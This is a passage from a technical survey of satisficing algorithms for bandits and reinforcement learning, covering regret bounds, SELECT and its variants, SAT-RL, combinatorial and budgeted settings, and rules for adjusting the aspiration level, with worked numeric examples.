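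Line 3 picks arms at random because the proof needs it. As in the argument for Simple-Sat, random picks ensure that the agent tries the best arm as often as any failing arm that is still in the running. But when no arm's average reaches S, they also make the agent try worse arms many times. With S = 0.75, even if the measured averages equal the true ones, the radio tries the 0.5 channel about 400 times and the 0.65 channel about 2,600 times before their optimistic estimates drop below S. Michel and colleagues also tested a version without line 3, called Sat-UCB+. They couldn't prove constant regret for it, and a reviewer found an error in an earlier attempt.

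The main experiment used 20 arms with average rewards from 0 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and the rewards were noisy (standard deviation 1). With the threshold S at 0.8, four arms were good enough. Over 100 runs, the satisficing regret of Sat-UCB and Sat-UCB+ leveled off, while that of UCB1 and three other algorithms kept growing. Sat-UCB+ did best, although it has no guarantee. The satisficing version of UCL did worse than the maximizing version it was based on, so adding a threshold to an algorithm does not always help. At S = 1, which no arm reached, Sat-UCB usually had somewhat higher standard regret than UCB1, particularly early on.

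Merlis and Mannor's lenient regret is a related measure that ignores any loss smaller than ε relative to the best arm. The reward an arm needs to count as good enough therefore depends on the best arm's mean reward, μ*. Their bound on lenient regret is constant only if μ* is within ε of the highest possible reward.

### SELECT: asking for proof that an arm is good

All of these algorithms depend on a finite number of arms and a gap between S and the best arm that falls short of it. Many real choices don't meet these conditions. A shop can charge any price between $0 and $4, and if some prices bring in enough revenue and others don't, there are also prices that fall short by a hundredth or a millionth of a cent. The satisficing gap is then zero and the term 2/d is infinite. An algorithm that drops an arm only after showing that it is bad needs about 1/d² pulls to rule out an arm that falls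 short by d. Each pull loses d, so the total loss from that arm is about 1/d, which is largest for the arms with the smallest shortfalls.

Feng, Ma and Zhu (2025), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, get around this by reversing the burden of proof. Their algorithm, SELECT, drops an arm unless the evidence shows that it is good. It works in rounds, and it uses an ordinary maximizing algorithm as a component, which they call the oracle. For a finite number of arms, round i goes like this:

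1. Run the oracle for 4^i steps, then pick one of those steps at random and take the arm it pulled as the candidate.
2. Pull the candidate 4^i times, whatever happens.
3. Keep pulling it as long as its lower confidence bound, the measured average minus √(4 ln n / n), is at least S. Here n counts the pulls since the start of step 2. When the bound drops below S, start the next round.

With the oracle, the agent doesn't have to try every arm. A maximizer whose regret grows slowly spends more and more of its time on arms close to the best, so an arm picked at random from its history tends to be a good one. The forced pulls keep a good candidate from being rejected too early, because with little data the lower bound would be far below S for any arm. Once the test begins, a bad candidate lasts only about one more step on average, even if it falls only slightly short of S.

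The drawback is that SELECT is slow to accept a good arm. With S = 0.6, the 0.7 channel has a margin of 0.1, and √(4 ln n / n) is still 0.16 after the 1,024 forced pulls of round 5. It falls below the margin, to 0.09, only after the 4,096 forced pulls of round 6, so the radio will first send at least 2,700 messages in five rounds that nearly always fail. But forced pulls of a good enough arm add nothing to satisficing regret.

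The total expected loss stays finite even though each round is four times as long as the last. The oracle's regret grows with the square root of its running time, so the bound on the loss in a round only doubles each time, ignoring logarithms. Once the rounds are long enough for the exceeding gap e, each one ends with a probability of at most 1/4. The bound on the expected loss from each further round is therefore about half the previous one, so the sum over all rounds converges.

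With K arms, the satisficing regret of SELECT is at most about K/e, ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound does not depend on the satisficing gap. If no arm reaches S, SELECT does about as well as its oracle, with a standard regret of roughly √(KT). On long runs, this guarantee is weaker than Sat-UCB's logarithmic one.

The same method works for infinitely many arms, as long as an oracle exists. If the average reward is a concave function of the choice, so that it has a single peak or plateau, the loss is again at most about 1/e, times a factor that depends on the number of dimensions. If we know only that the average reward can't change faster than some rate L, the loss in m dimensions is at most about L^m/e^(m+1). In two dimensions, halving the exceeding gap e makes this bound eight times larger.

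In the extended version of the paper, Feng and colleagues prove that these rates are close to the best possible. For any algorithm and any small e, there is a problem with K arms and exceeding gap e on which the satisficing regret is at least a constant times K/e. This is consistent with the bound of Garivier and colleagues, which doesn't depend on e, because the lower bound applies to the worst problem with a given e, and that problem also has a small satisficing gap. Feng and colleagues also describe a version of SELECT that rejects a candidate during the forced pulls if even its optimistic estimate drops below S. Its loss is about K/d or K/e, whichever is smaller, where d is now the satisficing gap.

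A satisficing problem with finitely many arms is therefore hard only if both gaps, d and e, are small, as with arms of 0.61 and 0.59 and S = 0.6. With arms of 0.7 and 0.5 and S between them, d and e add up to 0.2, so at least one is 0.1 or more and the problem can't be very hard. The figures of 201 and 3,811 both reflect the limits of Simple-Sat.

An algorithm with a good guarantee can still perform poorly. Feng and colleagues ran several algorithms 5,000 times on arms with mean rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with S = 0.7. Their improved version of SELECT had the lowest satisficing regret when its oracle was Thompson sampling. With UCB as the oracle, it did about as well as Sat-UCB and slightly worse than Sat-UCB+. The regret of Garivier and colleagues' algorithm leveled off after about 6,000 steps, but it was the highest of all. When S was above every arm's mean, that algorithm's standard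 regret grew linearly, as expected, because an agent that finds no candidates keeps pulling every arm in turn.

### Rare disasters

All the constants so far are averages over many runs. An average can be low even if the agent gets stuck with a bad arm for a very long time in a few of those runs. This matters to a hospital or a supplier that only gets one run.

Feng and colleagues call satisficing regret light-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls at least as fast as exp(−x^ζ) for some ζ between 0 and 1, up to constants and some dependence on T. They prove that SELECT's regret is heavy-tailed by this definition, because on some two-armed problem it is at least T/14 with probability at least ¼ exp(−2(ln T)²). At T = 1,000, however, this lower bound is about 10^−42, so the theorem alone doesn't show that such large losses are a practical concern.

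Their remedy, SELECT-LITE, lengthens the rounds more gradually and uses a wider margin in the final test. Its satisficing regret is light-tailed and still has a constant average. For a maximizer, a light tail makes the average grow faster. Feng and colleagues cite a proof by Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu that the average standard regret of any algorithm with a light tail must grow like a power of T instead of log T.

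SELECT-LITE's protection against large losses comes with a weaker bound on average loss. With finitely many arms, this bound grows like 1/e^1.4 for ζ = 0.1 and like 1/e^3.9 for ζ = 0.4, compared with 1/e for SELECT. In 10,000 simulated runs, large losses were rarer with SELECT-LITE than with SELECT, and its average loss was only slightly higher. The tail was thinner with ζ = 0.1, although in theory it should be thinner with ζ = 0.4. Feng and colleagues explain that with ζ = 0.1 the early rounds get longer faster, so the agent usually finds a good arm within one or two of them.

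### Pricing avocados

To test SELECT on a more realistic problem, Feng and colleagues used sales data for organic avocados in New York. Over 52 weeks in 2015, the average price ranged from $1.65 to $2.34 and weekly sales from 9,205 to 25,675. They fitted a linear model in which weekly demand is 32,724 minus 7,678 times the price in dollars, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 4,100. The agent then set prices between $0 and $4, and the model simulated demand at each price. Revenue was measured in units of $4,100, and the aspiration level was 8, or $32,800 a week.

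The best price on the fitted line is about $2.13 and brings in about 8.5 units, so a level of S = 8 is reachable, but S = 10, which was also tested, is not. At S = 8, SELECT's satisficing regret leveled off after about 3,000 steps, while that of three competitors kept growing. One was LinUCB, the maximizing algorithm that SELECT used as its oracle. The other two, Sat-UCB and Sat-UCB+, had to choose from a grid of prices and did not use the linear demand. At S = 10, SELECT had slightly lower standard regret than LinUCB.

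The level of 8 was not very demanding. On the fitted line, every price from about $1.61 to $2.65 meets it, and that range includes every weekly average in the data. A shop that kept charging prices already in use would have had no satisficing regret. The agent had to find this range from scratch, and since each step stands for a week of sales, 3,000 steps would take about 58 years.

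## Many states, limited budgets and changing environments

In the avocado simulation, this week's price had no effect on next week's demand, the shop never ran out of avocados, and customers' preferences never changed. The constant bounds on satisficing regret depend on all three simplifications. When actions have later effects, the agent faces an MDP, and the battery-powered radio already has 1,024 policies. The agent could treat each policy as an arm and run Simple-Sat, but the number of policies doubles with every additional level of charge.

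It is better to estimate the MDP itself, because each message sent at high power from a half-full battery is evidence about all 512 policies that use high power there. Michel (2024), in *Algorithms for Satisficing in Reinforcement Learning*, started with MDPs in which an action always leads to the same next state. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner then covered random transitions with an algorithm called SAT-RL. With N states and A actions, it works roughly like this:

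1. Try every action in every state at least N + 1 times.
2. From the results, estimate the average reward of each action in each state and the probabilities of where it leads. If some state looks unreachable from another, explore more.
3. Compute the policy with the highest average reward in the estimated MDP.
4. If that estimated average is at least S, follow the policy until the agent has visited every state the policy keeps returning to. Then update the estimates and go back to step 3.
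5. Otherwise, try every action in every state N more times and go back to step 3.

Much of the cost is travel. To try high power with a nearly empty battery, the radio first has to drain the battery. The diameter D of an MDP measures how long such trips can take:

The diameter D of a Markov decision process is the largest expected number of steps needed to get from any state s to any other state s′, when the policy π for each pair is chosen to minimize that number.

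D is the average length of the hardest trip when the agent takes the fastest route. The theorems require D to be finite, so the agent must be able to get from every state to every other. Without this condition, a single exploratory action could put the agent in a state from which it can never reach S again, and its regret would grow forever. For example, a self-driving car that tries every action in every state will eventually drive off a bridge. The theorems therefore don't cover irreversible mistakes, and SAT-RL does nothing to avoid them, since it tries everything before checking whether anything is good enough.

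### What the bound says

If the best policy's average reward is above S, the expected satisficing regret of SAT-RL is at most about

A N² D^3.5 / e² + A N² D_W³ d_max / d²,

ignoring logarithmic factors and a third term that is usually negligible. As before, e is the exceeding gap and d the satisficing gap, now between policies instead of arms, and d_max is the largest shortfall of any policy. The number of steps T does not appear, so the constant-regret result survives in MDPs.

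The first term covers exploration, which continues until the best policy looks good enough. The second covers the time the agent spends on policies that look good enough but aren't. Diameters appear because a small error about where an action leads can badly distort a policy's estimated average if a wrong move takes a long time to undo.

D_W, the worst-case diameter, is the longest average time to get from one state to another under any policy that eventually completes the trip, however bad. Suppose a robot in a corridor of ten cells chooses left or right at each step but slips and goes the other way 10% of the time. If it always chooses right, it gets from the left end to the right end in about 11 steps on average, so D is about 11. If it always chooses left, it still gets there eventually through a long run of slips, but this takes about 545 million steps on average, so D_W is about 545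 million, and the bound contains the cube of D_W.

So the theorem shows that the loss stops growing but gives almost no information about how large it gets. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner suspect that a better proof could replace D_W with D. They also show that no algorithm can guarantee a loss below the order of AN/d on every MDP, which leaves a very wide range for the true loss.

### When S may be out of reach

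SAT-RL explores forever if no policy reaches S. A second algorithm, SAT-UCRL, replaces step 5 with periods of UCRL2, a well-known maximizing algorithm, and makes each period about eight times as long as the last. UCRL2 considers all MDPs that are consistent with its data, assumes that the most favorable one is true, and follows the best policy for it. Its standard regret is at most

34 D N √(A T ln(T/δ))

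with probability 1 − δ. In the corridor, with δ = 5%, this bound is more than one per step, and hence empty, for the first 650 million steps or so. Loose bounds are common in this field, though the one for SAT-RL is extreme.

SAT-UCRL has the following guarantees, depending on where S lies.

| Position of S | Satisficing regret | Standard regret |
|---|---|---|
| Between the best policy and the next best | constant | constant |
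| At or below the next best policy | constant | can grow in proportion to T |
| Exactly at the best policy's average | no constant bound | as for UCRL2 |
| Above every policy | grows in proportion to T | as for UCRL2 |

In the top row, the satisficer finds the best policy and loses less while learning than a maximizer would because, as in bandits, S separates the best option from the rest. If S is at or below the value of the next best policy, an agent has to choose between finding the best policy and limiting its losses. An algorithm that reliably finds the best policy must keep retrying the others, and if some of them are below S, its satisficing regret keeps growing.

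### Learning less but planning as before

Step 3 is still ordinary optimization, as Ortner acknowledges, so SAT-RL maximizes when it plans. It satisfices in how much it learns, since lowering S only makes the agent stop exploring sooner.

This simplifies the proof, because if the best-looking policy fails to reach S, all the others fail too. But it doesn't save any planning, because SAT-RL repeatedly computes an optimal policy, and avoiding that computation is one of the reasons Michel gives for satisficing.

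Hajiabolhassan and Ortner mention a possible shortcut in a footnote. The usual way to compute the best policy is value iteration, which starts with a guess of how good each state is and improves it in repeated sweeps over all states. After each sweep, the planner has a policy and a limit on the error in its estimated average reward, so it could stop as soon as that average is certain to be above S in the estimated MDP. How much computation this would save remains open. Each sweep would still pick the best-looking action in every state, so the method would be optimization stopped early.

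Simon's remark about linear programming suggests a more thorough change. One can write the search for the best policy as a linear program and accept any policy whose average reward is at least S. In the worst case, this can't reduce computation much, because a planner that finds such policies quickly could also find the optimum quickly by repeating the search with higher values of S.

### Choosing among 10^47 assignments

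Planning becomes the main difficulty when one choice has many parts. *Multi-User mmWave Beam and Rate Adaptation via Combinatorial Satisficing Bandits* (Özyıldırım, Yaycı and colleagues, 2026) studies a network in which three base stations serve 15 users with narrow radio beams. Each user needs a station, one of its 120 beams and one of four data rates. That makes 1,440 options per user and about 10^47 combinations, or slightly fewer given each station's limited capacity. After each round, the learner finds out only which transmissions succeeded. S is a target for the average data rate per user.

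The SAT-CTS algorithm computes the best assignment according to cautious estimates of each option and plays it if its estimated value reaches S. If it doesn't, the algorithm tries the same with the measured averages. If that fails too, it runs Thompson sampling for a set number of rounds, doubling that number each time, and then checks again. Satisficing regret stays constant if S is reachable with some margin, and otherwise standard regret grows at most with (log T)². The proof covers only a version that resets its Thompson sampling at the start of each sampling phase, and its constants may grow exponentially with the number of users.

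In simulations with 30,000 rounds, the best assignment averaged 5.57 bits per second per hertz. The table shows average satisficing regret over 100 runs and includes a second version of SAT-CTS that retains what it has learned between phases.

| S (share of the best average) | SAT-CTS, reset | SAT-CTS, retain | Thompson sampling alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.79 (50%) | 57 | 51 | 630 |
| 3.90 (70%) | 217 | 205 | 1,155 |
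| 4.74 (85%) | 1,189 | 849 | 1,918 |
| 5.02 (90%) | 4,310 | 1,960 | 3,456 |
| 5.16 (93%) | 8,964 | 2,780 | 4,783 |

The retaining version always did better than plain Thompson sampling, but the resetting version, which is the one with the proof, did worse than Thompson sampling once S reached 90% of the best average. At S = 5.85, which no assignment reached, the retaining version had about the same standard regret as Thompson sampling, and the resetting version had almost three times as much.

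At low levels, the retaining version gives up a lot of speed to avoid a small shortfall. With S = 2.79, its standard regret was 67,179, against 11,866 for Thompson sampling, which means an average rate of about 3.3 instead of 5.2. It avoided a total shortfall of 579 but lost about 55,000 in throughput, which is worthwhile only if rates above 2.79 have no added value.

SAT-CTS always computes the best assignment according to its estimates, but it values every untried option at zero. It therefore finds only the best combination of the few options it has tried, which is far from the best overall. An agent that maximizes when planning can behave very differently from a maximizer if it learns little.

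Özyıldırım and colleagues also tested unreliable success reports. With S = 4.0 and 100,000 rounds, the resetting version had a satisficing regret of 186 with correct reports and 42,535 when each report had a 30% chance of being wrong. Such errors move every observed success rate toward one half, so an option that works 90% of the time appears to work 66% of the time, and a reachable level can look unreachable. The average rate was still 4.48, above the target, because good rounds made up for bad ones.

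### Holding one quantity to a level while maximizing another

The network's operator would probably want the highest speed that still leaves enough energy or reliability. Such problems can be described as a constrained MDP, in which the agent maximizes one quantity while keeping another within a limit. The battery-powered radio, for example, could minimize its energy use while delivering at least 60% of its messages. Unlike the average rule, this formulation also specifies which acceptable policy to choose.

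Hajiabolhassan and Ortner describe their problem as a constrained MDP with nothing to maximize. The strongest earlier result they cite is for ergodic MDPs, in which every policy eventually visits every state. There, an algorithm can keep its total constraint violation constant while its regret on the maximized quantity grows with √T. In a wider class of MDPs, which may also have states that the agent eventually leaves for good, both bounds grow with T^(2/3). SAT-RL has constant regret in every MDP with a finite diameter, ergodic or not, but only on average over runs. The earlier bounds hold with high probability but assume rewards and costs without noise.

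In the ergodic case, the total loss from keeping to a target level is bounded, while the loss from the quantity the agent still optimizes keeps growing. A designer who adds "and otherwise use as little energy as possible" to a satisficing task brings back much of the exploration that satisficing was meant to avoid.

### Limited budgets

In *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks*, Feng, Ma and Zhu (2026) extend SELECT to agents that must make a budget last for T steps, as a shop must with a fixed stock. Often no single arm is both good enough and within budget, so they let the agent choose a lottery over arms and compare S with the lottery's average reward. By this definition, an agent that tosses a coin between the 0.7 and 0.5 channels has no regret at S = 0.6, although counting this as no regret seemed wrong for ordinary bandits.

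A budget can make satisficing regret exceed standard regret, which is otherwise impossible as long as S is reachable. Suppose pulling an arm gives a reward of 1 and uses one unit of a resource, doing nothing gives 0, and the agent has T/2 units for T steps. Pulling the arm on every second step achieves the highest possible average reward, 1/2 per step, so standard regret is zero. But if S = 1/4, each of the T/2 idle steps adds 1/4 to satisficing regret, for a total of T/8.

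An agent that tosses a fair coin at each step has no such regret, since its average is 1/2 every time. Counting this as better service seems arbitrary, because a customer served on every second visit is no worse off than one whose service depends on a coin. The coin also makes the resource run out early about half the time, when heads come up too often. Over 10,000 steps, the agent spends an average of about 40 steps at the end with nothing left. This adds about 10 to its satisficing regret, and the loss grows with √T.

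The new algorithm, SELECTwK, therefore holds back a reserve of roughly √T units. In each round, it runs a maximizing algorithm for budgeted problems and averages all the lotteries that algorithm used, because any single lottery might use too many resources or earn too little reward. It mixes in some idle steps to lower consumption, then tests the result as SELECT does and also checks whether it consumes too much. If S is reachable, satisficing regret stays below a constant. With K arms and a suitable maximizing algorithm, the constant is about K/e, as in SELECT, multiplied by the number of resources. With an algorithm that has only an ordinary regret bound, it can be about K^1.5/e². If S is out of reach, standard regret grows about as fast as the maximizing algorithm's.

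Feng and colleagues tested this on a shop that charges a whole-dollar price from $1 to $10 and sells to each visitor with probability 1 − 0.1 × price. With S at $1 per visitor, satisficing regret leveled off after about 500 visitors when the shop had 0.6 items per visitor, and after about 1,000 when it had 0.4. The regret of a budgeted version of Thompson sampling kept growing. As with the avocados, S was easy to reach, because every price from $2 to $8 brings in at least $1.60 per visitor on average. With the smaller stock, though, the shop would run out if it always charged less than $6.

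The reserve is a practical weakness. With the constants in the published algorithm, the reserve would exceed the entire smaller stock at every run length tested, up to 6,000 visitors, so the simulations must have used a smaller one. For short runs, the guarantee holds only because its constant is larger than anything the agent could lose.

### One change is enough

No algorithm can guarantee constant satisficing regret if the environment changes even once. Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*, study bandits whose average rewards stay fixed between jumps at unknown times. At every moment some arm has an average reward above S, but it is not always the same arm. If there are L periods of fixed rewards and L is at least 2, the lowest satisficing regret that any algorithm can guarantee grows in proportion to L log T.

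In their hard case, one arm averages S + Δ and the other S − Δ, and the two swap places at each change. The regret is then at least of the order of

L ln(Δ²T/L) / Δ.

If the agent knew when the changes would happen, it could restart an ordinary satisficing algorithm each time, and its regret would be proportional to L, however long it ran. The logarithm arises because the agent doesn't know when the changes will happen.

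Suppose S = 0.6 and the radio uses a channel whose success rate may drop from 0.7 to 0.5 at any time. If the radio leaves after a few failures in a row, it reacts quickly to a real drop, but over a long period it will also have many false alarms, and each one sends it back to trying bad channels. To limit false alarms, it needs more evidence before leaving the longer it will operate. After a real drop, it then loses 0.1 on every message until it has that evidence. Zhang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this trade-off. An agent that does well must in effect find out when the change happened, which takes information proportional to log T, and it can get this information only from pulls that might be of the wrong arm.

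Their own algorithm matches the rate. It tries the arms in turn until one has clearly exceeded S over its most recent 1, 2, 4, 8 or more pulls, and stays with that arm until recent results show that it has clearly dropped below S. The standard for "clearly" is so strict that, in a run of a million steps with two channels, the radio would need about 16,000 messages on the 0.7 channel to confirm that it exceeds 0.6.

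The growth is slow. With Δ = 0.1 and one change, the logarithm in the lower bound rises from 8.5 at a million steps to 15.4 at a billion. Known methods for maximizers in changing environments have regret bounds that grow with √(LT), ignoring logarithms. Those bounds hold for any gaps between arms, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but a difference makes sense because a maximizer has to keep checking whether another arm has become better than the one it uses, while a satisficer only has to monitor its current arm.

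For the same reason, improvements don't harm a satisficer. If one arm stays above S throughout and no arm ever drops from above S to below it, Simple-Sat still has constant regret, however often the averages change. A drop below S can cause harm because Simple-Sat averages over all past rewards, so the longer an arm has been good, the longer Simple-Sat keeps choosing it after it goes bad. If the radio has sent 10,000 messages on a channel at 0.7 and the channel then falls to 0.5, its measured average stays above 0.6 for another 10,000 messages.

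## Moving the aspiration level toward the best option

If the radio's aspiration level is 0.675, only the 0.7 channel is good enough, so an agent that satisfices at this level also finds the best channel. Each message on the 0.65 channel adds 0.025 to satisficing regret and 0.05 to standard regret, and each message on the 0.5 channel adds 0.175 and 0.2. Each message therefore adds at most twice as much to standard regret as to satisficing regret. If an algorithm keeps its expected satisficing regret below some constant C however long the radio runs, its expected standard regret stays below 2C.

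A maximizer's standard regret has to grow with the logarithm of time. The two facts are consistent because Lai and Robbins's lower bound covers only algorithms that do reasonably well on every bandit problem, and a satisficer with S = 0.675 does not do so. If the third channel delivered 80% of its messages instead of 50%, the agent might settle on the 0.7 channel and lose an average of 0.1 per message from then on. Whoever set S at 0.675 gave the agent valuable information, namely that one channel is above that level and the others are below it.

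It is hard to know which aspiration levels lie between the averages of the best and second-best arms. If the averages of K arms are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the expected gap between the top two is 1/(K + 1), which is 0.11 for eight arms and 0.01 for 100. This is also the probability that an aspiration level S picked at random from the same range would fall in the gap. In *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, Tamatsukuri and Takahashi admit that knowing such a level is "a type of 'cheating'".

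Tamatsukuri and Takahashi suggest that several agents could find the interval themselves by working in parallel with different levels. If one agent succeeds at its level and the agent with the next higher level fails, the best average lies between those two levels. In a bandit, though, failure is hard to recognize. An agent with S = 0.72 needs about 2,100 messages on the 0.7 channel before the 0.02 difference between S and the channel's average is twice the standard error of the measured average. To put S between the averages of the two best channels, the agents also have to tell those channels apart, which satisficing was supposed to avoid.

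Ortner proposes to study algorithms that alternate between satisficing and adapting the aspiration level. He accepts that they can't improve on the best theoretical guarantees for maximizers, but hopes they will do better in practice. Montanuniversität Leoben's *From Satisficing to Optimization in Reinforcement Learning* describes his project, which runs from 2025 to 2027.

### A running account for each arm

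Risk-sensitive satisficing (RS), a learning rule that Tatsuji Takahashi and colleagues in Japan developed, has been the subject of several attempts to adapt the level. It gives each arm the value

(n / N) × (m − S),

where n is the number of times the agent has pulled the arm, N is the total number of pulls and m is the arm's measured average. The agent always pulls the arm with the highest value.

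Since N is the same for all arms, the agent can just as well rank them by n(m − S), the total reward from an arm minus S for every pull. With S = 0.6, each message that gets through adds 0.4 to the channel's score, and each lost message subtracts 0.6. An untried channel has a score of zero.

Suppose S = 0.6, and 11 of 20 messages got through on one channel and two of five on another. Both balances are −1, so the agent is indifferent between the channels, even though the first delivered 55% of its messages and the second only 40%. While every arm averages below S, the agent tends to prefer arms it has tried less, which makes it explore. Once an arm averages above S, further tries at that average raise its balance and make the agent more likely to stay with it. With S = 0.3, an arm that averaged 0.4 over seven pulls has a balance of 0.7 and beats an arm that averaged 0.6 over two pulls, whose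 balance is 0.6. The agent stays with the first arm as long as its balance remains ahead, and may never learn that the other is better.

Each pull changes an arm's balance by μ − S on average, where μ is the arm's true average. With S = 0.675, the balance of the 0.7 channel rises by an average of 0.025 per message, while the balances of the other two fall by averages of 0.025 and 0.175. If the agent is using a bad channel, that channel's balance falls until another channel's is higher.

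Tamatsukuri and Takahashi use this to argue that RS has finite standard regret when S is halfway between the best average μ* and the second-best average μ₂. After t steps, the best arm's expected lead over any other arm is about t(μ* − μ₂)/2, while random variation in that lead grows only with √t. The probability that another arm is ahead therefore shrinks exponentially, and the expected number of pulls of that arm is finite. Their bound is

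standard regret ≤ sum over inferior arms of (μ* − μ) × (1/2 + 4σ²/(μ* − μ₂)²),

where σ² is the variance of the arm's rewards or of the best arm's, whichever is larger. For the radio, this comes to about 98.

The proof has a gap, noted in a footnote to the paper. It treats the number of pulls of each arm as fixed, although it depends on earlier rewards. Reverdy and colleagues had to correct a similar mistake in their own proof. The conclusion is still right, and a simpler argument supports it. The agent pulls an inferior arm only while that arm's balance is at least as high as the best arm's. The best arm's balance tends to rise, so the expected depth of its lowest point is finite. An inferior arm's balance tends to fall, so the expected number of pulls before it drops below that point is also finite. If we treat the balances as continuous random walks, this argument allows about 350 messages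 on the 0.65 channel and 28 on the 0.5 channel, for a standard regret of about 23.

In simulations with 100 arms, RS had lower standard regret than UCB1-Tuned, a maximizing algorithm. But RS started with an aspiration level between the values of the two best arms, information that UCB1-Tuned did not have. Policy satisficing, which picks at random until some measured average reaches S, started with the same level as RS and did badly, because random picks add a lot of regret when there are 100 arms.

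*Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (Ito, Takahashi and Kono, 2025) used a neural network to extend RS to problems where the agent sees a description of the situation before each choice. The extended method had the lowest regret of the methods tested on an artificial dataset and on sensor data from the space shuttle, but the designer still had to supply S.

### What happens when the level is wrong

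RS is sensitive to the value of S. If no arm reaches S, every balance falls. The agent always pulls the arm with the highest balance, so the balances fall together, and each arm's share of the pulls ends up inversely proportional to its shortfall from S. For the radio, this gives the following long-run behavior.

| S | Share of messages on the 0.7, 0.65 and 0.5 channels | Standard regret per 1,000 messages |
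|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | all on 0.7 or all on 0.65 | 0 or 50 |
| 0.675 | all on 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.701 | 97.6%, 1.9%, 0.5% | 2 |
| 0.75 | 59%, 29%, 12% | 38 |
| 1 | 41%, 35%, 24% | 66 |

With S = 1, the agent does only a little better than a radio that picks channels at random, which would lose 83 per 1,000 messages. When S is out of reach, Sat-UCB switches to a maximizing algorithm, and its standard regret then grows only logarithmically. Judging by the table, RS could be improved by starting S too high and lowering it to just above the best average. The agent would then try every arm first and spend nearly all its remaining time on the best one.

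Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, give RS a new interpretation and a rule for lowering S. Adding S to every arm's value doesn't change which is highest, and turns the value into an estimate of the arm's average reward:

estimate = (1 − share) × S + share × measured average,

where share is the arm's fraction of all pulls. A Bayesian learner's estimate has the same form. It starts from a prior mean, an expectation held before seeing any data, and moves away from it as data come in. In RS, S takes the place of the prior mean, and the weight of this prior equals the number of pulls of all the other arms.

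The estimate for an abandoned arm therefore drifts back toward S. Shinriki and colleagues simulated two arms that paid 0.2 and 0.8, with S = 0.6, and made the agent alternate between them for 100 steps before it could choose. At that point the estimate for the bad arm should be about 0.4, halfway between its average and S. If the agent then ignores that arm until step 1,000, the estimate rises to 0.58, although the agent has learned nothing new about it. Shinriki and colleagues call this pseudo-forgetting, because the agent still has all its data. The drift doesn't make the agent return to the bad arm while the other arm is above S, since the bad arm's estimate approaches S from below.

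The comparison with Bayesian learning is loose, as Shinriki and colleagues acknowledge. A proper prior wouldn't become stronger just because the agent tried something else. They haven't compared the model with behavioral data, but they suggest testing in animals whether the value of an abandoned food source drifts toward the animal's current aspiration level, for example by changing how hungry the animal is.

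### Lowering an impossible level

The rule for lowering S applies when the best measured average is below the original level. Let g be the best measured average, and let m and n be the measured average and the number of pulls of another arm. The agent computes

w = exp(−n × kl(m, g)),

using the same kl as in Lai and Robbins's bound. w is close to 1 while there is little evidence that the other arm is worse, and falls toward 0 as evidence accumulates. The arm's candidate for the new level is

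g + (g − m) × w / (1 − w).

The agent uses the highest candidate among all the arms, but never goes above the original level.

Suppose the radio starts with S = 1 and its measured averages equal the true ones. After ten messages on each channel, the 0.65 channel's candidate is about 1.54, so S stays at 1. S falls to 0.76 after 100 messages on each channel and to 0.7002 after 1,000. The radio explores widely until it can tell the two good channels apart, and then it nearly stops exploring.

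Shinriki and colleagues tested this on eight arms with random mean rewards, in 1,000 runs. When they set the original aspiration level halfway between the two best arms, RS had lower standard regret than Sat-UCB+, the variant of Sat-UCB that did best in Michel and colleagues' experiments. With S = 1, the regret of plain RS grew linearly, while RS with the adjustment rule again did better than Sat-UCB+. Softsatisficing, a randomized relative of RS, had almost the same regret as plain RS at S = 1. This makes sense because Softsatisficing picks each arm with a probability inversely proportional to its measured shortfall, and plain RS ends up picking the arms in the same proportions.

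The finite-regret theorem doesn't cover the adjusted version. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi showed that S may move as long as it eventually stays strictly between the two best averages, but the adjustment rule keeps S above the best measured average, so S may never enter that interval. No rule that starts from S = 1 could give constant standard regret on every problem, because the agent has no more information about the arms than a maximizer does and the logarithmic lower bound therefore applies to it. With an unreachable starting level, the adjusted agent is a maximizer that uses S to control how much it explores.

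### Realistic but ambitious

The idea of reaching the optimum by moving the aspiration level is older in economics. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996), in *Case-Based Optimization*, studied a decision maker who judges an action by how it turned out in similar past cases. For each past case in which they chose the action, the decision maker subtracts the aspiration level from the payoff and multiplies the difference by the case's similarity to the present one. The action's value is the sum of these products. In a bandit every case is equally similar, so the value is n(m − S), the same running total as in RS.

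Gilboa and Schmeidler adjust the aspiration level S according to two principles, realism and ambition. A realistic decision maker repeatedly moves S part of the way toward the best average found so far. An ambitious one also either starts with a very high S or occasionally raises S to a fixed amount above the best average. These raises must continue forever, but the fraction of steps on which they occur must go to zero.

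If the decision maker adjusts the aspiration level realistically and starts it high enough, they will, with high probability, choose a best arm almost all the time in the long run. The required starting level depends on the arms and on the desired probability. Occasionally raising the aspiration level works better, or as Gilboa and Schmeidler put it, "it is more important not to lose hope than to have great expectations". With these increases, the decision maker chooses a best arm almost all the time in the long run with probability 1, for any arms and any starting level.

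An agent with only one of these properties can fail to favor the best channel. If a realistic agent without ambition starts with S = 0.4 and tries the 0.5 channel first, it may be satisfied. S then rises toward 0.5, the best average the agent has seen, and the agent may never try the other channels. An agent that starts with a very high S and never lowers it is about equally dissatisfied with every channel, so it uses them about equally often. An agent with both properties tries every channel and then spends less and less time on the inferior ones.

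An agent can choose a best arm almost all the time without keeping its total regret low. If it spends √T of its first T steps on inferior arms, for example, its regret grows much faster than log T. Gilboa and Schmeidler wanted to explain how people who satisfice might learn to maximize in a problem that repeats often enough, so the speed of learning mattered less to them than it does to bandit theorists.

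Their result also depends on treating the arms as unrelated. According to *Case-based learning with different similarity functions*, it generally fails when experience with one action also affects the value of similar actions. With a concave similarity function, the decision maker ends up choosing only actions at the edges of the available range. A shop that could price avocados anywhere from $0 to $4 would end up charging only $0 or $4, both of which are bad prices. Changing the similarity function and the rule for S can restore the result.

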